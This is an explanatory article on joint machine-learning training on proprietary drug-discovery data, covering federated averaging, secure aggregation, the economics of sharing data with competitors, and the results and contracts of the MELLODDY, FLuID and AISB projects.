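# Compensation and governance for joint AI training on proprietary data

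## Joint training on private data and why it raises questions of payment

In joint training on proprietary data, several organisations build one machine-learning model from records that they do not disclose to one another. Proprietary data is data that a company holds privately and can lawfully withhold, such as unpublished laboratory test results. An organisation whose data helps train the model is a contributor, and contributors who sign an agreement to train a model jointly form a consortium. The main technique is federated learning, in which each contributor computes changes to a shared model on its own machines and sends out only those changes.

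Phone makers, car makers and hospitals have all used federated learning. Most of the examples here come from the drug industry, because its companies compete directly and each has spent decades collecting data that the others want.

### Why the useful data sits with competitors

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so chemists want to predict how a candidate molecule will fit against its target and how tightly it will bind. AlphaFold3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the structure of the molecule and protein together, as does OpenFold3, an open reproduction by a group led from Columbia University. Both learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the main public archive of experimentally determined protein structures. RCSB PDB (2026) counted 251,806 entries in the archive on April 1, 2026.

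Few of those entries show a drug. According to Apheris' web page *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, about 10,600 of more than 240,000 entries, or a little over 4%, contain an approved or investigational drug. Apheris, a Berlin company, runs joint training for several drug firms and makes money from this shortage. Its chief executive, Robin Röhm, gave a lower share, about 2%, in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, but he was counting structures paired with "druglike" molecules, so the share evidently depends on the definition.

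Röhm expected each of five drug companies to train on roughly 4,000 to 8,000 protein-drug pairs from its own library. The definitions may not match exactly, but that would put one company's private data on the same order of magnitude as all the comparable data in the public archive. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* quotes John Karanicolas, who heads computational drug discovery at AbbVie, telling *Nature* that the PDB lacks "exactly the data that's present in our internal data". Karanicolas is in a position to know, but he isn't an outsider either, because AbbVie belongs to the Apheris network.

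Public projects are trying to fill the gap. The University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026) describes a release of X-ray images of 699 compounds bound to one viral protein, with binding strengths for 601 of them. The university calls this one of the largest public datasets for a single protein target, which gives some idea of how little data is public.

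*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes MELLODDY, a project in which ten drug companies trained a model together. Patents do not yet cover the vast majority of the companies' data, so the companies treat it as trade secrets. Rivals could learn about a company's business strategy even from the fact that it has tested a particular compound.

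### One round of federated learning

The term comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, whose photos and typed messages are too private to upload. Between companies the procedure is much the same. Training goes in rounds, and one round has four steps:

1. A coordinating server sends every participant the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters.
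2. Each participant trains the model a little further on its own data, adjusting the parameters so that the model makes fewer errors on that data.
3. Each participant sends back its model update, meaning the change to the parameters that it computed from its own data in this round. The data stays where it was.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving more weight to participants with more data, and the result becomes the shared model for the next round.

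McMahan and colleagues called the method federated averaging. If participant *k* holds nₖ records, all participants together hold n, and wₖ is the model that participant *k* ends up with after its local training, then

new w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

For example, two companies, X with 300 records and Y with 100, might jointly train a model with a single parameter, currently 2.0. Local training moves the parameter to 2.4 at X and to 1.6 at Y. The new shared value is (300/400) × 2.4 + (100/400) × 1.6 = 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2. Averaging the updates instead of the trained models gives the same result: 0.75 × (+0.4) + 0.25 × (−0.4) = +0.2, and 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2.

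The weights in this formula depend only on the number of records. Suppose X's 300 records are mostly near-copies of one another, while Y's 100 cover a family of molecules that X never tested. Y's data might improve the finished model more, yet X has three times Y's weight in the average. A consortium that paid its members by these weights would pay for the number of records, regardless of how much they improved the model.

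Averaging two neural networks often fails to produce a usable one. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average performed badly when the models had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either model. Step 4 therefore works because everybody receives the same model in step 1.

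A consortium has perhaps five or ten members, and normally all of them take part in every round, whereas training across phones uses a random fraction of a very large number of devices each time. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes a run across five drug companies. Each company returned an update of roughly 2 GB every few minutes, and the server could not average the updates until the slowest company had sent its own. A 24-second lag at one company in each round would therefore add 40 minutes over 100 rounds. Before training began, the companies also had to agree on a common format and on quality thresholds, and each checked its own files because none could inspect another's. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, lists such operational complexity among the method's drawbacks, along with privacy risks and the chance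 that the model ends up more accurate for some groups than for others.

### Hiding each company's update

Each company keeps its records but sends out its updates, and an attacker who gets hold of an update can sometimes work out which records lie behind it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of the updates but no single contributor's update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) builds it from random masks that cancel. Suppose X, Y and a third company, Z, have updates of 5, 3 and 4. Each pair privately agrees on a random number, which one company adds to its update and the other subtracts. X and Y agree on 20 (X adds), X and Z on 7 (Z adds), and Y and Z on 15 (Y adds). X therefore sends 5 + 20 − 7 = 18, Y sends 3 − 20 + 15 = −2, and Z sends 4 + 7 − 15 = −4. The server receives only these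 masked values, none of which resembles the true update, but their sum is 12, the same as 5 + 3 + 4. The real protocol does this for every parameter and uses clock-style arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, so that each masked value looks perfectly random. It also has a recovery step, because the masks fail to cancel if a participant drops out halfway.

The protection requires more than two companies, because with only two, each could subtract its own update from the total and get the other's. Computation limits how many can take part. Every pair of participants needs a mask, and the server's work grows with the square of the number of participants. *DisAgg* (2026) identifies this growth as the main drawback of the standard protocol. It matters when thousands of phones take part, but is a much smaller concern for ten companies, which make only 45 pairs.

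### Other ways to train together

Companies could instead hand copies of their data to a trusted third party, which pools them and trains the model. This is the cheapest option in computing terms. It would also make payment simpler, since whoever holds all the data can retrain the model without any given company's share and see how much worse it gets. The objection is that everything then depends on the third party, and Oldenhof and colleagues rejected pooling for MELLODDY because it could open one partner's data to others. At the far end lie methods that compute directly on encrypted data. Oldenhof and colleagues considered those too slow for datasets of this size. (Secure aggregation is a narrow and cheap relative of such methods, since all it has to compute is a sum.)

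Secure hardware falls in between. Some processors can prevent a machine's operator from reading the data inside them, and can issue a signed statement of which program they are running, so a company can check the program before it releases any data. The data still leaves the company's premises, and the company must trust the chip's maker instead of the operator. The two approaches can also be combined. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest using such hardware for the initial exchange of keys, the one stage of their protocol where participants would otherwise have to trust the server to act honestly.

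### Free copies and stronger rivals

Whichever method a consortium picks, every member can receive a full copy of the resulting model without leaving less for the others. The simplest rule is therefore to give everyone the whole model, and Apheris says that members of its network who take part in a project receive the model it produces. But under that rule, a company that contributed 8,000 structures gets the same as one that contributed 800. This invites free riders, participants that take the joint model while contributing little or nothing.

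The other economic fact is that a copy, though free for the consortium to make, may harm a member when a competitor receives it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, give the example of a city with a few taxi firms. Each firm could schedule its drivers better with the others' trip data, but sharing its own data would improve its rivals' scheduling too.

They work this out with a textbook market model. In the version where two companies choose how much to produce, a company's profit is the square of its output, and its output is proportional to

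2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂

where c₁ is its own cost per unit, c₂ its rival's cost, and γ the similarity of their products, from 0 for unrelated goods to nearly 1 for interchangeable ones. More data lowers costs. A company therefore gains from sharing only if twice its own saving is larger than γ times its rival's saving. Two companies with equal amounts of data save equally and always pass this test.

X and Y, with 300 and 100 records, are in a worse position. In the simplest learning task in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, the part of the cost that data can remove shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Pooling gives both companies 400 records, which saves Y nine times as much as it saves X, because Y started with fewer records. X comes out ahead only if γ is below about 0.22, meaning that the two hardly compete. For a harder task, where the removable cost shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the limit rises to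 about 0.31. This agrees with the paper's general finding that companies share more readily when their products differ and when the task is hard.

So in this example X, the larger contributor, may well refuse a free exchange. But as long as the savings are small relative to total costs, Y gains more than X loses at any value of γ. Y could therefore pay X enough to leave both better off, which is probably the clearest economic case for compensation.

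Competing companies may have reason to share data even without payment. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, study companies that compete for customers on the precision of their models, and prove that some degree of sharing always leaves every company better off than none. Their preferred contract gives the company with the most data all of the shared data and the smaller ones only part of it, so that relative market shares stay the same. *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (2024) reaches an even more optimistic result. In its model, competing companies do best by contributing all their information, even though others free-ride.

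These results depend heavily on their assumptions. Both Tsoy and Konstantinov and Colin-Mourre and colleagues treat every company's data as a sample from the same source, so that only the amount differs. Drug companies' data differs in more than amount, since the MELLODDY partners had little overlap in the tests they ran. Patients also don't choose a drug company for the precision of its software. A better model helps a rival in this industry slowly, through drugs that may reach the market years later, and the market models don't establish how much that should concern a company.

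### The four questions

A consortium has to decide what each contribution was worth, what to give in return, who owns and controls the result, and how to prevent cheating and leaks.

The value of a contribution matters most when there is money to divide, for instance if the members sell the joint model to an outsider. The number of records is a poor measure of that value, as X and Y showed, and the value of one company's data depends on what the others bring. Even an agreed score does not determine whether the reward should be cash, a better version of the model or the same copy that everyone gets. Contracts have to settle who owns the model. In the Apheris network, the finished model belongs to the members who took part in the project, and *Nature*'s report, as quoted by Human Progress, mentions no plans to offer it to anyone else. Such an agreement still has to cover what happens if a member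 leaves or is bought by a competitor.

Cheating and leaks are hard to treat separately from the other problems, because measures against leaks interfere with scoring contributions. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, point out that most scoring methods need to see the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. One practical method that still works is for each company to calculate its own score and report it to the server. The paper assumes that companies will train honestly, because they all want a good model, but will inflate their scores if they can.

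## MELLODDY: ten drug companies train one model

MELLODDY was the first industrial-scale attempt at this kind of joint training. It ran from June 2019 to May 2022 with EU backing, and ten drug companies took part: Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier. Drug companies have since moved on to other joint efforts, two of which appear in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. But MELLODDY's participants published a good deal about how the system worked, what it cost and how much the models improved.

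According to Owkin's *MELLODDY* (2020), the drug companies started the project by jointly calling for a platform that would let them learn from each other's data without seeing it. They issued the call through the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a partnership between the EU and the European drug industry. Owkin, a Paris AI company, coordinated the winning bid. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, supplied the machine-learning software, a Budapest university worked on privacy, and four other organisations, including Nvidia, handled the rest.

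### A shared trunk and private heads

The companies wanted to predict the results of assays, which are laboratory tests of, for example, how strongly a compound blocks a given protein. For each assay, the model predicts either whether a molecule is active (classification) or the measured value (regression). Unlike AlphaFold3, it does not predict three-dimensional structures.

A neural network needs numbers as input, so each company first converted each of its molecules into a fingerprint, a list of about 32,000 ones and zeros. Software breaks the molecule into small fragments, each an atom and its neighbours up to three bonds away, and assigns every fragment a position in the list. A one at a position means the molecule contains a fragment assigned there. There are far more possible fragments than positions, so unrelated fragments sometimes share a position. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog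 review whose author once worked under the project's leader, Hugo Ceulemans, considers 32,000 positions a bit too few. The partners also tried three other kinds of fingerprint, which showed no clear advantage.

The network has two parts. Oldenhof and colleagues illustrate them with a version that has a single hidden layer. If x is the fingerprint, the predictions for company *p* are

h = σ(W₀x)

ŷₚ = Wₚh

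The first line is the trunk. It multiplies the fingerprint by a table of weights, W₀, and passes each result through a simple curve, σ. The result is h, a list of numbers describing the molecule. The second line is the company's head, which uses another table of weights, Wₚ, to turn h into one prediction for each of the company's assays. All ten companies share W₀, but each keeps its own Wₚ private.

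In each training step, a company works out how both tables should change to reduce the errors on a batch of its own data. It applies the changes to its head directly and sends out only the changes to the trunk.

One company's data can therefore improve another's predictions for a different assay. Suppose X tests whether compounds block an ion channel in the heart, and Y tests how fast liver enzymes break them down. Both results depend partly on how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. If training on Y's data makes the trunk better at inferring this property from a molecule's fragments, X's head can use that information, even for molecules unlike any that X has tested.

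The heads were private because a list of a company's assays would show rivals what it was working on. Owkin said this went beyond the privacy requirements of ordinary federated learning, in which the participants normally all know what the model is meant to predict. The secrecy also meant that two companies that had tested compounds against the same protein could not merge their results, because the model treated each company's assay as a separate task. *Paper comment* calls the setup very secure but argues that it significantly limited how much the companies' results could inform one another. However, companies could agree to share a head for commercial tests that contract laboratories perform, such as standard safety panels.

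### Preparing data alike without showing it

The companies' results came from ten separate data warehouses. To make them compatible, the partners approved a joint manual, and each ran the same program, MELLODDY-Tuner, on its own premises. Company staff chose the assays and converted the units. The program then standardised the chemical structures, computed their fingerprints, checked that the measured values were plausible, combined repeat measurements and dropped assays with too few results. The training platform held only the fingerprints and numbered columns of results, never the assay names or original structures. Only the company that supplied a column knew which assay it came from.

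Setting molecules aside for testing was harder. If X sets aside a molecule while Y trains on the same one, or on a near-twin, the trunk has in effect already been trained on it and X's test becomes too easy. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even the fact that two companies hold similar structures is sensitive, so the companies could not simply compare all their molecules and keep similar ones together. Each needed a rule that it could apply alone. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists code for one such rule, locality-sensitive hashing, among the project's public outputs. It computes a group number from the molecule alone, so identical molecules land in the same group at every company, and similar ones usually do too.

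A consortium starting today might have less data harmonisation to do. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) reports that newer model designs can learn across differing datasets that have not been fully harmonised.

### Running the platform

Each company stored its data and did its share of the computing in its own Amazon cloud account, while Owkin ran the central account that combined the updates. The companies used secure aggregation with two changes to the standard protocol. They removed the recovery step for participants who drop out, and required everyone to stay connected throughout. They also added an extra mask that was shared by all the companies but hidden from the server. In the earlier example, the server obtained 12 as the sum of the updates from X, Y and Z. If each company had also added a secret 50, the server would have obtained 162, and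 only the companies could have subtracted the 150.

Without secure aggregation, an attacker holding one company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's data. Even with secure aggregation, if someone tests the shared model for a compound before and after a company leaves, a change in the result may reveal whose compound it was. As a legal remedy, Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups.

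An outside firm audited the platform, each company's security experts examined the findings and the code, and at least three drug companies had to review every later change. A ledger recorded all activity, much like a bank statement (Borfitz, 2019, *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development*). Only a company's own staff could enter its account, so outside engineers had to help fix bugs in systems they could not access, and one company's mistake could mean extra work for the other nine.

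Although the data stayed in place, the second year's run transferred about 714 terabytes over three months, according to Kubermatic's *MELLODDY meets year two objective*. In the third year, the partners spent $1.189 million on computing for 219 training and evaluation plans. A typical plan passed through the data about 20 times, which took between a day and a half and almost eleven days at the speeds Oldenhof and colleagues report.

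### The data and the measured gains

*MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, 2023), the main results paper, reports over 2.6 billion data points on more than 21 million molecules and over 40,000 assays. The companies cared most about results from the main assays, in which a laboratory tests each compound at several concentrations. Oldenhof and colleagues put these at roughly 100 million measurements, or about 4% of the total. Most of the data came from auxiliary assays, such as rapid screens that test a compound at a single concentration. The companies trained on these auxiliary results but left them out when judging the models.

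The companies' 2.6 billion results cover only about 0.3% of the 840 billion possible combinations of their 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays.

To test whether joint training helped, each company compared the joint model with one it had trained on its own data alone, using the same underlying software. The companies tuned the settings by training models on 60% of the data and evaluating them on another 20%. They then retrained the models on that combined 80% with the best settings and tested them on the remaining, unused 20%. Finally, they trained models on all the data. This left none for testing, so Oldenhof and colleagues could only assume that these last models were better still.

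For classification, the main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). The model ranks molecules from most to least likely to be active. At any point down the list, precision is the share of molecules so far that are active, and recall is the share of all active molecules found so far. The curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking. For regression, the measure was R², which is also 1 for perfect predictions and is 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average.

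Oldenhof and colleagues describe the joint models as typically 4% better at classification and 2% better at estimating values. These percentages are easy to misread, because they express the gain as a share of the distance that was left to a perfect score:

gain = (joint score − own score) / (1 − own score)

According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, the companies' own models had an AUC-PR of 0.6 to 0.8 and an R² of 0.3 to 0.4. A company that started with an AUC-PR of 0.70 and closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score of 1 would reach 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.712. One that started with an R² of 0.35 and closed 2% of the gap would reach 0.363. So the data of nine competitors raised a typical score by only about 0.01.

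That is roughly the project's target, which MELLODDY slides give as 1% in AUC-PR. *Paper comment* argues that even a slight increase can matter when companies use such models to choose among very large numbers of molecules. It also questions why the paper did not report enrichment, meaning how many more active molecules a chemist would find near the top of the list. Enrichment would have been easier for a company to put a price on. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's final report to the EU, calls better predictions "the most realistic short-term proxy" for more efficient drug discovery. These results do not measure the gain in money or laboratory time.

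Heyndrickx and colleagues found markedly larger gains on pharmacokinetic assays, which measure how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a compound, and on safety panels, which look for unwanted effects. Gains were also above average on assays for which companies were still collecting data. A likely reason for the pharmacokinetic and safety gains is that every drug company needs this information about its compounds, whatever disease it works on, so the companies' tests have more in common.

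Adding data, including the cruder auxiliary data, kept improving the models, but with diminishing returns. This complicates payment, because the same dataset adds less when it joins nine others than when it joins one. Later sections score contributions with the Shapley value, which averages what a dataset adds over every order in which the datasets could join.

### Reach into unfamiliar chemistry

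A company can calculate AUC-PR and R² only for molecules whose results it already has. Its partners' data might help most with molecules unlike its own, but it has no results to check those predictions against. A partner may well have measured those molecules, but it doesn't share the results. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) therefore proposes a measure that needs no known results for the new molecules.

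It comes from a technique called conformal prediction, which works in three steps:

1. The company sets aside some molecules with known results for calibration.
2. For a new molecule, the software tries out both labels, active and inactive. It computes how unusual the molecule would be among the calibration molecules that really have that label.
3. It rejects a label if the molecule would be among, say, the most unusual 5%.

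A molecule may be left with one label, both, or neither. One label is a definite prediction, while two mean the result is inconclusive. Conformal efficiency is essentially the share of molecules that get a definite prediction. If it rises from 50% to 55% on a set of 1,000 molecules, the company has definite predictions for 50 more.

In interim results from June 2022, the median increase across the ten companies was 5.5% and the largest was 9.7%. Later figures are higher, with Oldenhof and colleagues reporting a typical increase of 10% and the cancer review a median of 12%. Improvements in the final run may explain part of the rise, but it isn't clear why the two later figures differ.

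The 5% error rate holds only if the new molecules are statistically similar to the calibration set, which is least certain for unfamiliar chemistry. *Paper comment* raises this problem and adds that most of the new definite predictions were that a molecule is inactive. Such predictions still help a company decide what not to make, but most molecules are inactive in most assays anyway.

### Uneven gains

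All ten companies reported an improvement, but its size varied. *Paper comment* mentions gains of up to 12.5% in classification, about three times the typical figure, and up to 4.8% in regression, more than twice the typical figure. These apparently apply to the companies that benefited most. For the second year's run, the MELLODDY slides give an average AUC-PR gain of 1.63% on pharmacokinetic assays, with a standard deviation of 0.013. If the standard deviation is the spread across companies on the 0-to-1 scale, it equals 1.3 percentage points, and some companies probably gained almost nothing that year.

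The two main papers also differ slightly on how widespread the improvements were. Oldenhof and colleagues report improvements for every company on every measure, but Heyndrickx and colleagues write that each company improved its "classification or regression models", which could mean that some companies improved only one of the two.

A consortium considering compensation would benefit most from knowing whether the companies with the least data gained the most, as Y did in the market model above. Outsiders cannot match a company's gain to the size of its contribution, because the platform anonymised the scores before displaying them.

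An option called model fusion let each company use whichever model did best on each assay, including its own. This limits the technical risk of taking part, but not the commercial risk. In Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022), Owkin's Mathieu Galtier argued that "no one loses out when collaborating" because the method protects sensitive data. But the project compared each company only with itself, so its results cannot show whether any company fell behind a rival.

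### What each company paid, gave and received

The budget was €18.4 million. According to VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform*, the drug companies contributed €10 million and Nvidia €120,000. Public grants covered the remaining €8.3 million or so. The drug companies' contributions averaged €1 million each, but individual shares may have differed. Large drug companies receive no EU money through IMI projects and mostly contribute in kind, chiefly their researchers' time, so much of the €10 million was probably not cash.

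According to the final report, all ten companies contributed "the better part of their accumulated discovery data warehouse". In return, each received the common trunk to use with its private head. Ceulemans told Borfitz that the companies were free to use any predictions the project produced.

The published accounts describe no payments between the companies for data and no rewards based on measured contributions. Oldenhof and colleagues discuss contribution scores mainly as something a consortium would need if it sold the model, and note that secure aggregation makes the scores harder to compute.

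Two features of the design nevertheless favoured companies with more data. First, every data point counted equally by default, as in federated averaging, so a large contributor could expect the trunk to suit its own chemistry better. The partners also tried weighting the companies more equally, but the default worked better for the joint model. Second, the trunk could not make predictions without a private head, which a company needed its own assay results to train. A free rider with no data would therefore have received only a way of turning molecules into lists of numbers. A company with a little data was in a much better position, because it could train a head on the same trunk as everyone else.

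This even exchange was probably easier to agree on because the participants were all large companies and public money paid for almost half of the work. The technical partners had their own reasons to join. *We are Owkin* (Galtier, 2022) lists gains for Owkin that include proof that its technology worked, experience at scale and potential customers.

### After the funding ended

The project initially promised a "service-for-fee vehicle" that would make the technology available to the rest of the industry, according to CORDIS. The final report, which covers the period up to May 2022, still describes this service in the future tense and lists follow-up activities as expected to launch in 2023. Owkin invited interested parties to start or join new consortia, according to Medical Valley EMN's *MELLODDY project has successfully demonstrated that collaborating in AI for drug discovery*.

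The partners released MELLODDY-Tuner and SparseChem, the core machine-learning software, as open source. They kept the trained models private, and all ten companies said they aimed to use them internally. The slides describe the planned service as a platform that would work with any data and any model, so its customers would have paid for the software and infrastructure. If the companies had sold predictions from the trained trunk, they would have needed a way to divide the income.

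## Later drug-industry pilots: FLuID, AISB and TuneLab

The ten companies in MELLODDY supplied the same kinds of data and received the same trunk. Later projects have used other arrangements. In FLuID, companies share their predictions for public molecules instead of model updates. In the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, which Apheris runs, five companies improved an openly available model and kept the improved version for themselves. Eli Lilly owns TuneLab and lets small biotechnology firms (biotechs) use its models in return for training on their data. The publicly funded OpenBind project avoids this exchange by producing new data for everyone.

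| Project | What goes in | What comes out | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLuID | Eight companies' predictions for public molecules | A model trained on those predictions | Whomever the partners choose, since it runs without private data |
| AISB, first project | Five companies' private protein structures | An improved version of OpenFold3 | The five companies |
| AISB Bind | Four companies' structures, binding measurements and screening results | A model of binding strength, still in training | The companies taking part |
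| TuneLab | Lilly's models and the biotechs' data | Lilly's models, updated over time | Lilly and eligible biotechs |
| OpenBind | Newly measured structures and binding strengths | An open dataset and an open model | Anyone |

### FLuID: private models label public molecules

FLuID stands for federated learning using information distillation. Thierry Hanser and colleagues described it in a 2025 paper, after a trial by eight drug companies and Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit that makes software for predicting toxicity. The method has four steps:

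1. Each company trains a model of its own, called a teacher, on its private data.
2. Every teacher predicts the same property for a shared list of public molecules.
3. A coordinator combines the teachers' predictions into one label per molecule.
4. A new model, the student, trains on the public molecules and their labels.

Suppose X, Y and Z want to predict whether a molecule blocks an ion channel in the heart. For one public molecule, their teacher models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. A plain average makes the label 0.6. But if X and Y have each tested hundreds of similar molecules and Z has tested none, Z's prediction is little better than a guess. Weights of 45%, 45% and 10% raise the label to 0.775. Setting such weights requires judging which company knows most about each molecule, and setting payments would require much the same judgment.

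The companies don't need to use the same software or stay connected for weeks, because each can send all its predictions at once. Anyone with a copy of a FLuID student can also use it immediately, whereas a MELLODDY company needed its own test results to train a private head. This makes the student easier to sell or give away, but also easier for free riders to use.

Contributions should also be easier to measure. If the coordinator can see each company's predictions separately, it can leave out one company's, train another student model and check how much accuracy drops. The companies would not have to do any more work or disclose anything more. In MELLODDY, secure aggregation hid the information needed for this comparison.

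The method's weak point is its list of public molecules. If X has tested a family of molecules with no relatives on the list, little of that knowledge reaches the student. The student also copies the teachers' mistakes, because it learns from their predictions rather than laboratory results. Hanser and colleagues tested the method first on public data divided among imaginary companies and then with the eight real ones. They acknowledge that fitting the shared model to each partner's own chemistry remains a challenge.

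### AISB: five companies improve an open model

The first AISB project started from OpenFold3, the open reproduction of AlphaFold3. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, drug companies fund open models like it to avoid depending on Google. They therefore have reason to support a public model even if they keep their own improvements private.

The non-profit OpenFold Consortium trained an early preview of OpenFold3 on public experimental structures and more than 13 million synthetic ones. The AISB companies fine-tuned a later version, Preview 2, by continuing its training on more specialised data. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson were the founding members. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in October 2025, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025).

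The five companies trained on 20,167 private structures, an average of about 4,000 each. That is at the bottom of the range Röhm had expected, but Apheris says the structures roughly tripled the drug-relevant data available for training.

Training took close to a month on 16 high-end Nvidia processors at each company. The models were too large to average after every adjustment, so each company made ten adjustments between exchanges, each based on eight batches of its data. A company whose computers, software or security approvals weren't ready had to wait for the next training cycle.

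Apheris had all five companies train at the same pace, mainly so that they would contribute equally and a faster one would not pull the model towards its own data. The companies then do equal amounts of training, but their contributions may not be equally useful. Suppose one company has 3,000 structures and another has 6,000. If both make the same number of adjustments and the server gives their updates equal weight, each of the smaller company's structures has twice the influence of each of the larger company's. MELLODDY, by contrast, counted every data point equally by default.

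### Two measures of a correct structure

The companies tested the resulting model, AISB-1-Fed, on another 1,056 private structures that they had held back from training. They used two measures that compare a predicted complex (a protein with a small molecule, or ligand, bound to it) with the one found by experiment.

The first measure, PL-lDDT, scores the predicted interface, where the ligand meets the protein. Scores of the lDDT type compare the distances between atoms that lie close together in the real structure with the same distances in the prediction. They are calculated by finding the share of distances that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (Å), then averaging the four shares. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are typically about 1.5 Å apart. If the four shares are 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%, the score is 0.80, which just meets the AISB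 test's threshold of 0.8 for a good interface.

The second measure, bisyRMSD, judges the ligand's pose, meaning its position and orientation. Software lays the predicted binding site over the real one and measures how far each of the ligand's n atoms is from its true position. If those distances are d₁ to dₙ, then

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

The software also allows for symmetry, because rotating a ring of identical atoms may make no observable chemical difference. A pose counted as correct if its RMSD was no more than 2 Å. A four-atom ligand with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 3 Å has an RMSD of 1.73 Å and passes. If the last error is 4 Å, the RMSD rises to 2.18 Å and the pose fails, even though the other three atoms are still only 1 Å off. Because RMSD squares the errors, one badly placed end of a molecule can make the whole pose fail, which is one reason to report the interface as well.

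Models of this type usually propose several structures for a complex and rank them by confidence. Apheris labels its results "ranked selection", which presumably means that they reflect only the top-ranked structure. That is the sensible choice, since a chemist with a new molecule wouldn't know which of the proposed structures was right.

### How much the private structures added

Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives the scores before and after tuning, and Apheris' *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data* adds the average for public models. The scores for Boltz-2, the strongest public model in the test, come from *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易) that draws partly on a report in *Nature*.

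| Model | Good interfaces | Correct poses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 Preview 2, before tuning | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Average public model | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Boltz-2 | about 40.9% | about 36.5% |
| AISB-1-Fed | 52.1% | 46.8% |

Tuning raised the number of correct poses from about 305 to 494 out of 1,056. Part of this gain was catching up, because the untuned OpenFold3 was worse than the average public model. The tuned model's lead over Boltz-2, about 11 percentage points for interfaces and 10 for poses, is a better guide to what the companies now have that others lack. A score near 50% in a random sample of this size has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because structures from the same project resemble one another, but a 10-point lead is still unlikely to be due to chance.

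Another possible explanation was that AISB-1-Fed had been trained on newer public data. To check, the team tuned a second copy of OpenFold3 Preview 2 only on public structures released up to 19 November 2025. This control scored markedly lower than AISB-1-Fed, according to 网易, so the private structures accounted for the difference.

A company deciding whether to join wants to know how much better the joint model is than one it could tune alone. Apheris reports that AISB-1-Fed beat every model tuned on a single company's data, but the leads it highlights are over public models. Those leads don't separate the value of a company's own private structures from the value of its partners'. Suppose the public model gets 36% of interfaces right and the joint model gets 52%. If company X could reach 48% alone, its partners' data adds only 4 percentage points. If company Y could reach just 40% alone,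 its partners' data adds 12 points. The gain over the public model is 16 points in both cases, so it can't settle what either company should pay or receive.

The choice of test structures makes the result more credible. Each company held back some of its own structures and, according to NetEase, deliberately chose them from projects that were unlikely to appear in the other companies' training data. This addresses MELLODDY's problem of near-identical molecules at different companies. However, all the test structures came from the five companies that supplied the training data. The test shows that the model works well on the kind of chemistry those companies do, but a sixth company with different interests might see a smaller gain.

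AISB-1-Fed was also better than public models at predicting the interfaces between proteins, a benefit the companies had not aimed for. It predicted these interfaces well in 62.6% of the 443 multi-protein complexes in the test set, compared with about 40% for public models. A value function that measured only predictions of ligand binding would have given nobody credit for this benefit.

NetEase (网易) says the industry judged MELLODDY's improvement to be modest, and attributes AISB's larger improvement to a better underlying model, more mature engineering and better federated learning methods. MELLODDY expressed gains as a share of the distance left to a perfect score. On that scale, AISB-1-Fed's lead over Boltz-2 would be about 19% for interfaces and 16% for poses. MELLODDY's typical gains were 4% and 2%. But MELLODDY compared the joint model with what each company had achieved using its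 own private data, which is much harder to beat than a public model like Boltz-2. The two projects also predicted different things, so these figures cannot show that federated learning itself has become several times more effective.

As of September 2026, the team had not run AISB-1-Fed on public benchmarks or compared it with the newest rival systems, according to 网易, so outsiders could not rank it. Public benchmarks can overstate a model's accuracy, though. On one called PoseBusters, AlphaFold3 places more than 75% of ligands within 2 Å of their true position, and Boltz-2 does about as well. On the AISB companies' structures, Boltz-2's success rate at the same 2 Å limit was less than half that. Gabriele Corso, the chief executive of Boltz, has a commercial interest in a rival model but found the result plausible, because his company had seen clear improvements when it tuned models on drug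 companies' private data.

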